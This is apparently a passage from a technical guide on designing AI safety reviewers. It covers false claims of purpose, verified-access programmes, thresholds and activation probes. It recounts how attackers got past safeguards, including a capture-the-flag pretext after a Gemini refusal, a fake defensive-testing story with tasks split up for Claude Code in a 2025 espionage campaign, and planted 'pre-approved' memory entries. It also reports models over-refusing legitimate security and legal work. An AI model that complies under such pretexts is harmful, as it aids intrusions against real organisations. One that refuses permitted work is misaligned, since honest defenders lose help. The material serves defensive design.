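Another operator claimed to be testing a home network's protection against floods of traffic. The model built the tool after some questions about the target. The claim became implausible only later, when the operator asked for help managing what turned out to be nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object, but the basic tool already worked.

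Models didn't always accept such claims. When one user wanted to test a company's infrastructure, the model asked for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written description of the permitted work. In another set of logs, a model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. But in other conversations with the same operator, a remark such as "it's my own site" came shortly before attempts to break in. Asking for proof also helps little if the user can satisfy the request by typing more text.

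Some attackers avoided repeating the claim in each conversation. One wrote in the assistant's persistent memory, which the assistant reads at the start of every session, that all targets were "pre-approved". A reviewer that sees this memory may mistake it for background information or even developer instructions. The software should label the memory as user-written so that the reviewer gives it no more weight than the same words in a prompt.

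### What the logs can't establish

Cisco Talos doesn't give the total number of logs or a refusal rate, so "usually" can't be converted to a percentage. The logs also come only from attackers who carelessly exposed their files. Attackers who gave up after a firm refusal would have left little to find, which makes claims about purpose look more effective than they are. More careful attackers may use methods that don't appear in these logs.

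Some people in the sample may not have been attackers. The researchers found it difficult to tell whether some operators' clients were real. One set of files listed the systems that a bug bounty programme allowed people to test, the systems it excluded and the payment for each kind of flaw. The researchers judged the files' owner to be a legitimate researcher. Such detail is slightly better evidence than a bare claim because it takes more effort to invent, but an attacker can use a model to help invent it.

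In many of the conversations, the model might also have complied without the claim. Cases in which it first refused and then complied are stronger evidence. In one that Google described in November 2025, an attacker asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The attacker asked again, posing as a participant in a capture-the-flag contest, and Gemini helped. The attacker kept using the same story for several weeks. This is only one case, though, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds without a new story.

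Both accounts mostly record the behaviour of chat models and coding agents, which are trained to help the person making the claim. A separate reviewer has a different task and might be less trusting. The logs are therefore a good source of claims for testing a reviewer, but they don't measure how often a reviewer would believe those claims.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known use of a false purpose involved a much more capable attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

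The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude then carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, including scanning for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

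The attackers' lie about their purpose worked long enough for them to launch the campaign. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the attack involved thousands of requests, with several operations per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

The account is Anthropic's own and omits the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the story or the splitting of tasks contributed more. A genuine test has a client who knows about it, and an attack on some 30 organisations in several countries at once is hard to reconcile with an ordinary contract, though a real testing firm might also have used many agents at high speed. A reviewer with access to the whole campaign would have had good reasons to doubt the story, even though no single request contradicted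 it.

### Judging the content whatever the claim

The simplest remedy is to judge the request and the answer as if the user had given no reason. The builder asks whether the answer would be acceptable to give to everyone who might plausibly send the request, including people who would lie about their purpose. The user doesn't need a good reason if the answer passes this test, and an unchecked reason shouldn't change the verdict if it fails.

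OpenAI trains chat models along similar lines. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that focuses on whether the model's output is safe, whereas older training taught the model to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The newer training rewards answers within the rules for being helpful, either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering alternatives. For a dual-use request, the model learns to give the harmless part, such as a general explanation without detailed instructions. According to the paper, this made models safer than the older training did on dual-use requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

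A reviewer that reads answers can apply the same principle. It can allow a general explanation of how malware survives a restart and block working code, without deciding whether the user is a student. The chat model can still use the claim to make its answer more relevant, for example by choosing hospital examples for someone who says they look after a hospital's computers. The reviewer only has to ensure that the claim doesn't get the user an answer it would otherwise block.

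This principle should apply only to claims that would loosen the safeguards. If a user asks about sedatives and mentions wanting to drug a flatmate, the reviewer should take the stated purpose into account. Users who mean no harm rarely say such things outside fiction or a joke, so the statement is strong evidence of harmful intent. An attacker gains nothing by adding it, which is another reason to believe it.

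Ignoring users' claims about their purpose works less well when professionals need the dangerous details. A penetration tester, for example, may need working exploit code, not just a general explanation. A reviewer that looks only at the content of such a request must either block the tester or let an attacker through. To tell them apart, the builder needs some evidence that a user can't simply make up in the prompt.

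### Comparing verdicts with and without the claim

A rule to disregard unverified claims is worth including in the reviewer's policy, but the builder can't assume that the reviewer will follow it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that unsupported claims of authorisation made models acting as reviewers approve more harmful requests, and that telling them to distrust such claims helped some models but not others.

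A builder can measure how much a user's stated purpose affects the reviewer's verdict by scoring the same request with and without it. The comparison also needs a version with irrelevant text of about the same length, because any added text can change a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding harmless Wikipedia articles pushed reviewers' verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms but also caused reviewers to miss harmful requests. In the persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues, supposedly neutral wording also made a large difference.

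Let $s$ be the reviewer's score, $x$ the request, $c$ the claim and $n$ the neutral text. The effect of the claim is

$$\Delta = s(x + c) - s(x + n).$$

If $\Delta$ is negative for harmful requests, attackers gain by making the claim, and if it is positive for harmless ones, honest users lose by explaining themselves. Both can happen in the same reviewer, so the builder should measure $\Delta$ separately for harmful and harmless requests, because the two errors could cancel out in an average over all requests.

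*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open chat models that a law firm or court could run on its own computers. Each model received 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, both alone and with an introduction. In one introduction the user claimed to be a defence lawyer, and in another to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. Both claims significantly increased refusals in three of the models, while the fourth, Qwen 3, hardly ever refused anything. Gemma 4 and Apertus refused more often after either claim than after an introduction that openly told them to ignore their restrictions.

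One test used 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments. When the user claimed to work for a supreme court, Llama 3.1 refused 69.0% of the English versions, compared with 18.8% when the user gave no role. The increase was much smaller in German, from 25.6% to 28.5%. Gemma 4 refused almost nothing in either condition. The main comparison did not include a control with an irrelevant introduction of similar length, so the extra text, rather than the claim, may explain part of the increase.

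These models reacted to claims in the opposite way from the models in the attackers' logs. The results don't conflict, because the models were different and were doing different tasks. But a builder can't predict from either result whether a particular reviewer will trust claims too much or treat them as a sign of guilt.

The working system can also make this comparison by having the reviewer score each request twice, once with the claim removed, and using the higher score. This stops a claim from lowering the score, but takes roughly twice the compute. Another model also has to remove the claims, and it may miss some or delete part of the request. If the verdict depends on the claim, the software could offer the user a way to verify it instead of refusing outright. Another option, which takes less compute, is to train the reviewer on pairs of examples that differ only in the claim and have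 the same label, so that it learns to disregard the claim.

### Training models to infer intent

A user's stated purpose may also conflict with what the rest of the prompt is meant to obtain. Two groups have trained models to work out the user's intent for themselves and write it down before they answer or give a verdict.

Yeo and colleagues did this with chat models in August 2025, in the training described earlier, which used five or ten times as many harmless prompts as harmful ones. The models learned to begin every answer with a short account of what the user wanted, without stating whether the request was harmful. The researchers feared that a model that had to label requests would sometimes mislabel a harmless one and refuse it.

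Besides rewording, they tested an attack that keeps adjusting a prompt for up to 200 tries. Training reduced its success rate from 90% to 7% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 63% to zero on GPT-4.1 mini. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack still succeeded 49% of the time, down from 99%. After training, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini also refused fewer harmless prompts that look harmful, such as one from a student who wanted to "smash" an exam. Llama's accuracy on a set of science questions fell slightly, by 4.8 percentage points.

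One of the experiments is particularly relevant to a separate reviewer because it shows that one model can work out the intent and another can act on it. Untrained models received accounts of intent written by the trained models, together with jailbreak prompts that had previously worked. The jailbreaks then succeeded far less often on Llama and almost never on GPT-4.1 mini, though Qwen improved less.

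In June 2026, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues applied the idea directly to reviewers in *Paved with True Intents*. They started with WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts, and kept those that a set of classifiers rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. For each prompt, people then wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve and judged how harmful it was. The resulting set has 1,275 difficult prompts and 1,724 annotations, because some prompts had more than one annotator.

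They trained reviewers on these annotations in four ways and measured their average F1 on five public tests.

| Training method | What the reviewer learns from | Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The human account of intent and the label | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.792 |
| Preference learning | Human annotations paired with a model's mistaken ones | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.812 |
| Distillation | A larger model's reasoning, written with the human annotation in view | Gemma 3 12B | 0.822 |
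| Reinforcement learning, label only | A reward for the right label | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning, label and intent | A reward for the right label and the right intent | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without special training. The preference learning result comes from the best of several versions, and the average over ten was 0.795.

In reinforcement learning, the reviewer wrote 16 attempts for each prompt and learned from the rewards they received. The full reward was a product:

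$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{label}} \times R_{\text{length}} \times R_{\text{intent}}.$$

A wrong label reduced the whole reward to zero. A right label earned little if the reviewer had misunderstood what the user wanted, so the reviewer couldn't do well by guessing labels. Both versions in the table had to write down an intent, but only the better one was rewarded for getting it right. The increase from 0.818 to 0.836 suggests that identifying the intent correctly helps more than just stating one. The better version was also rewarded for the length of its account, which may have contributed a little.

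The reward for intent raised scores most on the real conversations in ToxicChat and on XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that look harmful. On WildGuardTest, which includes many adversarial prompts, it slightly lowered the score, from 0.871 to 0.863. The reward seems to have helped mainly with telling harmless requests from harmful ones in ordinary language. That is valuable, but a builder worried about jailbreaks would most want better detection of disguised harmful requests.

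Ferrao and colleagues also found that the reviewer trained by imitation often missed a harmful prompt because it had repeated the user's cover story as the user's intent. About 70% of this reviewer's mistakes were corrected by at least one of the other Llama reviewers. The rest involved many dual-use requests and prompts with misleading stories.

Some of those mistakes may be impossible to avoid from the text alone. The annotators saw only the prompt, so they recorded the most plausible intent rather than the user's actual intent. When two people judged whether the same prompt was harmful, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A reviewer trained on such judgments can learn to recognise a harmful request inside a story, but if a penetration tester and a criminal send identical prompts, it will infer the same intent for both and be wrong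 about one.

### Honest professionals who get refused

Critics of strict reviewers object that ignoring context harms people who defend systems against attacks. Campbell and colleagues tested three models released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, with 2,390 legitimate requests from the student competition, in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave evasive answers 12.2% of the time. The rate was 34.3% for requests to analyse malware and 43.8% for requests to make systems harder to attack.

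The models refused 21.8% of the requests that claimed authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students may have made the claim mainly in more sensitive requests, so the researchers also rewrote the refused prompts without it. This reduced the refusal rate for that group from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself caused many of the refusals. The researchers also report a 50% refusal rate for prompts that had both a claim and words such as "exploit" or "payload", but their figures imply only about ten such prompts.

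They suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks. The invented example shows how this reaction could be correct on average if attackers make the claim more often than honest users, yet still be wrong about nearly everyone who makes it. With a sample of only honest users, researchers can measure how much the reaction harms those users but not how many attacks it prevents.

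Determined attackers can also switch to another model. In one of the cases that Cisco Talos describes, an attacker whose model kept objecting switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. Security staff often can't switch, because their employer decides which models they use. The protection a refusal gives therefore depends on how much more the guarded model can do than the alternatives. The objection to refusing is strong for tasks that any freely available model can perform.

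Believing users' claims about their purpose would also help anyone who copies an honest user's words, so a better first step is to stop penalising users for making such claims. In the student competition, this would have brought the refusal rate for those who mentioned authorisation close to the rate for everyone else, without giving attackers a phrase that gets them answers.

A reviewer can also use context from a source that the user doesn't control. In Choi and Kwon's tests, information about the system's state came from the test environment, not the user. The reviewer that received it blocked no correct actions, while the same model without it had a false positive rate of 25%. A product for security teams could similarly give the reviewer a list of servers that the customer has proved it owns.

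For the requests that remain, a developer can ask for proof of identity. Anthropic directs higher-risk dual-use work to a verification programme that lets defenders keep using the models (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*).

This still leaves out honest people who have no credentials, such as students, hobbyists and the only technician at a small charity. In the invented example, they make 5,880 of the 9,800 honest requests. A real professional record doesn't rule out malice either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who had broken into several companies and claimed to have also collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of them.

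## Verifying who the user is instead of taking their word

Under verified access, a developer loosens some safeguards for users whose identity or institution it has checked outside the conversation. A checked credential gives a reviewer better evidence than a typed claim because few attackers have one. Anthropic was doing this by hand in May 2025, exempting some users from its classifiers after examining their organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run formal programmes, with separate applications for cybersecurity and biology.

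### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers its most capable model as Claude Fable, which is generally available, and as Claude Mythos, which is only for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards differ.

Fable's safeguards cover work that many professionals do every day. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026), the company began letting Fable users look for software vulnerabilities. The safeguards still redirected penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws to the less capable Opus models. They also redirected life sciences research and development.

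Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company restricts biologists along with everyone else. Useful research can involve dangerous material. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also expects sophisticated attackers to present dangerous work as ordinary research. It therefore blocks help with such work for unverified users and gives scientists access through a separate programme.

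The safeguards make little difference on general tests. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The 5.1 versions were further apart on a coding test, at 60.9% and 55.8%. These gaps are a poor measure of what a penetration tester or virologist loses, because most tasks in these tests don't trigger the safeguards.

This way, the developer has to train only one chat model. The user's account determines which rules the reviewer applies. The software has to send the account information to the reviewer separately from the conversation, because users could fake it there.

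OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its main models for vetted organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* directs organisations that need its most capable biology models to a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, a specialist model.

### Applying to Anthropic's cyber programme

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Its *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current terms.

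| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
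| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants first prove who they are. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant then describes the work and how Claude will help with it.

Defense Access requires little further evidence. For Red Team Access, a penetration testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A small firm with no such proof needs all of the following:

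- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognised certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

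Some conditions still depend on the applicant's word. Organisations only have to attest that they have the required security controls, which for the upper two tiers include background checks. A registered company is easier to hold responsible for a false statement than an anonymous user, but Anthropic's published terms don't say that anyone inspects these controls.

Approval removes only some of the blocks. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference at every tier. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, even from a verified user. The biology safeguards stay on, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers will sometimes block permitted security work. By default, it keeps participants' data to look for misuse.

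### The other programmes

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives scientists access to Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out in September. US export controls had earlier interrupted access to Mythos 5. Anthropic now invites life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2.

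OpenAI's biology programme puts more of the responsibility on the customer. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The approved application limits how the organisation may use its access. The organisation must also have controls against misuse by its own staff, put a named person in charge of those controls, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

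A second scheme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks weapons-related material and monitors for abuse.

OpenAI runs a program for security work called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it started in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who provide more proof that they are defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the factors OpenAI considers, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That last factor could favour a large security company over an equally honest person who looks after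 one small network.

Figures on uptake are scarce. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, which gives Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It also reports that Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because demand is high. Neither fact shows how many applicants Anthropic rejects, or how many of the rejected applicants were honest.

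### What a verified identity doesn't settle

A real scientist can still have harmful aims. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One was the chikungunya proposal mentioned earlier, which came from a group tied to a military research institute. In another, a scientist in a country where Anthropic blocks Claude spent weeks trying to make H5N1 bird flu better suited to spreading between people.

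These cases show that confirming someone is a scientist doesn't establish what their research is for. They don't show that a verification programme failed, because some of the researchers used dummy accounts or intermediaries. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder that military affiliation doesn't establish the purpose either, since the US military also studies diseases that threaten its troops. To judge whether work belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding and the country's other activities. A reviewer has almost none of this information, and an application form collects only part of it.

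Refusing everyone from a suspect institution would also block a lot of harmless work. Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts in a separate 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", and most were ordinary civilian science.

Verified accounts are also worth stealing, because whoever controls one gets its looser safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic was already paying outside companies to watch black markets for leaked credentials. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme have had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device. Members who don't return to standard access. For its Defense Access tier, Anthropic limits the life of API keys, the codes that let software use an account, to seven days, and it will stop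 accepting them on 15 December.

These measures make an account harder to steal, but a verified user can still share access or run someone else's request. For the upper tiers, Anthropic lets organisations add only members of the team named in the application. But on a Team plan, Defense Access covers every user in the organisation, including people whose identity Anthropic hasn't checked.

Someone approved for one kind of work might also use the access for another, so Anthropic requires separate approval before a company uses its access to serve customers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, which would give people outside the programme much of what verified users get.

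Misuse that looks like the approved work is harder to stop. A penetration tester with Red Team Access might target a company that never hired them. In-house teams must confirm when they apply that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But when a request arrives months later, the reviewer may have only the user's statement that this test is authorised.

The chat model may not be sceptical either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A builder should therefore test the reviewer with false claims at every tier, including claims from accounts that have passed the identity check.

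*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for combining identity checks with continued monitoring, as banks do to prevent money laundering. It points out that identity checks alone can't detect gradual misuse, while monitoring without verified identities can't establish who was responsible. Its design first verifies the researcher and the institution, then screens outputs and looks for suspicious patterns over time.

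Anthropic's programme mostly follows this approach, but organisations exempt from data retention can use it internally with nothing stored, which makes gradual misuse harder to detect. OpenAI says in its Japanese application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it doesn't expect verification to prevent all misuse. It expects the checks to reduce the risk substantially when combined with its other safeguards.

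### Who gets left out

Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme. It lets a freelance bug hunter confirm a vulnerability, but developing an exploit requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can apply for. OpenAI's biology programme excludes individuals. Small institutions may struggle to meet the requirements too, because background checks, managed devices and staff to oversee access cost money.

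One early case suggests that the cyber checks can be quick for someone with a public record. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved by the company within three hours. The newsletter concluded that early approvals favoured people with published work tied to a specific organisation, such as conference talks or named vulnerabilities. A capable beginner has no such work, but the case predates the three tiers, and Defense Access now requires less evidence than Red Team Access.

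Part of Anthropic's reply is that most people don't need the programme, because the company's generally available models can review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. An applicant who doesn't qualify for a higher tier may still get a lower one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in credits for organisations that improve the security of open-source software. The credits help those who can't afford the model, but they don't help a researcher qualify for the tier they need.

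Security companies complain that attackers face no such restrictions. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode said that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI", SecurityBrief reports. Lambert was welcoming the verification programme, which ArmorCode uses, so he was arguing more for giving defenders access quickly than against checking them. Attackers can also try another model. When Claude refused the group behind the chikungunya proposal, the group took its request to a model with weaker safeguards, although Anthropic didn't disclose whether that model answered.

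### Privacy and the power to decide

Verification also requires users to hand over sensitive documents. When Anthropic began asking some users for ID in April 2026, people worried that it might store their data or use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and doesn't train models on it. An outside company, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, but Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

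These assurances cover what Anthropic intends to do with the data, but Persona could still be breached, or a court could order disclosure. The check is also harder on people who publish under a pseudonym. Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the person it is verifying, so pseudonymous writers may have to reveal their legal names to get credit for their work.

The objection about power is that private companies decide who counts as a legitimate scientist or defender. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's biology terms go further, letting it suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for the safety or security of its services or business. In the essay *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a security practitioner compares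 Anthropic's programme to the checks banks make on their customers and questions whether the company's motive is safety or protection from liability for future attacks.

The motive matters less to a rejected applicant than whether anyone outside the company can review the decision. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down for the cyber programme can apply again after seven days with better evidence, but the new application also goes to Anthropic. The US government takes part in some of these programmes, but that could make access harder for researchers in countries it distrusts. It has not set general rules for the developers. In a LinkedIn post that Gounder quotes, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and disclosing the five biology cases, and added that the company had acted voluntarily and that no US policy requires developers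 to assess their models for such risks.

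## Setting the threshold and deciding what a flag does

Most reviewer models output a score, and the developer has to decide how high it must be before the system acts on it. The right threshold depends partly on how rare harmful requests are and partly on what a flagged user loses. The developer can change what the user loses, because a flag doesn't have to lead to a refusal.

### False alarms when harm is rare

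In the earlier example of 1,020 prompts, about 2% were harmful. Suppose instead that a popular service handles a million exchanges and only 100 are harmful. (These figures are also invented.) A reviewer with 90% recall catches 90 of the 100. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges (0.001 × 999,900), so more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms.

| Recall | False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
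|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| 90% | 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Halving the false positive rate keeps 500 harmless exchanges from being flagged and nearly doubles the share of flags that are correct. Perfect recall hardly changes that share, but it stops ten more harmful exchanges, which could matter far more if one of them is about a weapon. For half the flags to be correct, the reviewer could flag only about one in every 11,000 harmless exchanges.

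Getting the second row's results requires a better reviewer. A builder who only raises the threshold gets something more like the fourth row, with 500 fewer false alarms and ten more misses. That builder has implicitly accepted one extra miss for every 50 false alarms avoided.

### What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful, $L$ the harm that a flag would prevent, and $c$ the cost of flagging a harmless exchange. A flag is worthwhile when $pL > (1-p)c$, which gives the threshold

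$$p > \frac{c}{c+L}.$$

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold for flagging an exchange is a 1/1,001 probability of harm, or about 0.1%. A developer worried about catastrophic harm should therefore flag many exchanges that are almost certainly harmless.

The formula requires the reviewer's scores to be accurate probabilities, which they often aren't, and nobody can put a reliable figure on $L$ for a biological weapon, so builders use rougher methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind chose thresholds for reviewers that look for cyberattack requests. The company minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

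These weights treat one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms, even though the false positive rate has a weight of 50 and recall has a weight of 5. The weights apply to rates, and in the invented traffic one percentage point of recall is a single exchange, while one percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 exchanges.

Because security questions have a low weight, errors on them have little effect on the choice of threshold. At the threshold this method chose, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. A security professional would get false alarms about ten times as often as an ordinary programmer.

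Anthropic's researchers start instead from a limit on refusals. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, allowed refusals in 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Such a limit is easy to check, but WildChat contains general conversations, so a reviewer can stay within the limit and still refuse a large share of the requests from the few chemists in it.

### The cost of a second look

A cascade needs two thresholds, one for a first reviewer that uses little compute and reads everything, and one for a better reviewer that reads only what the first sends it. Suppose the first reviewer sends on 100,000 of the million exchanges, including 99 of the 100 harmful ones. Harmful exchanges are then about ten times as common in the second reviewer's input. If the second reviewer catches 90% of those 99, the cascade's recall is 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. The second reviewer can't recover anything the first one missed,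 so the first threshold should be as low as the compute budget allows.

The first threshold affects the total cost less than the price of the first reviewer does. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first reviewer accounted for 77% of the cost, so sending half as many exchanges to the second reviewer would have saved only 12%. Halving the first reviewer's price would have saved 38%, and replacing it with a probe saved far more.

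### How a probe scores an answer

Before a probe's result becomes a probability, it is a raw score for each token, $z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$, which is positive if the activations point to harm and negative if they don't. The averaging that Cunningham and colleagues used in training covers the latest $M = 16$ of these scores:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose one odd word scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −4 each. The odd word alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average over all 16 tokens is (8 − 60)/16 = −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%. Sixteen tokens in a row that score 2 average 2, or 88%, so consistent moderate scores still produce a high probability. When the probe is in use, a running average replaces the window. It mixes each new score with the previous average, so the software stores only one number.

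Another difficulty is that each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% on that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, so that the tokens with the highest scores mattered most. The probe can then give the shared paragraph a low score with almost no penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. This suits a streaming reviewer, because a single flag stops the answer.

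For the open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate reviewer with 4 billion parameters. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the best probe for Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attacks, almost as few as a fine-tuned classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did, which is a good reason for its flags to trigger a second check rather than an automatic refusal.

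Long prompts are a particular weakness for probes. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks in very long ones that were mostly computer code. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because a few harmful lines hardly affect the average of several hundred thousand tokens. A design that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The design they selected takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%.

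That probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues combined the two by allowing prompts that the probe scores below a low threshold, flagging those it scores above a high one, and sending the rest to Gemini. The combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. A story that gets a very low score from the probe never reaches Gemini, so the combination depends on the probe being right when its scores are very low or very high.

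### Anthropic's production figures

In Cunningham and colleagues' production system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The table compares the system's cost and refusals with those of the earlier designs.

| System | Compute, first design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
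| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Only part of the fortyfold saving over the single exchange classifier comes from the design. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the newer classifier in the second stage, so the cascade and the probe account for a roughly fourteenfold saving.

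The team measured the 0.05% in December 2025 by running the system on real traffic alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. In the hypothetical million exchanges, that would be about 500 flags. The paper contrasts the figure with the 0.38% reported for the first design in 2025, but its table lists 0.073% for the team's own version of that design. By that comparison, the production system refuses modestly less than the first design and slightly more than the two designs in between, and its big advantage is that it uses less compute.

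Anthropic has kept the arrangement in later products. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, a probe checks every request to Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity risks and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and output.

### Refusal and fallback

A refusal is the simplest response to a flag and usually the worst one for a harmless user. It is the default in Anthropic's interface for developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the customer's program gets back a reason and a category, which it can use to select its next step.

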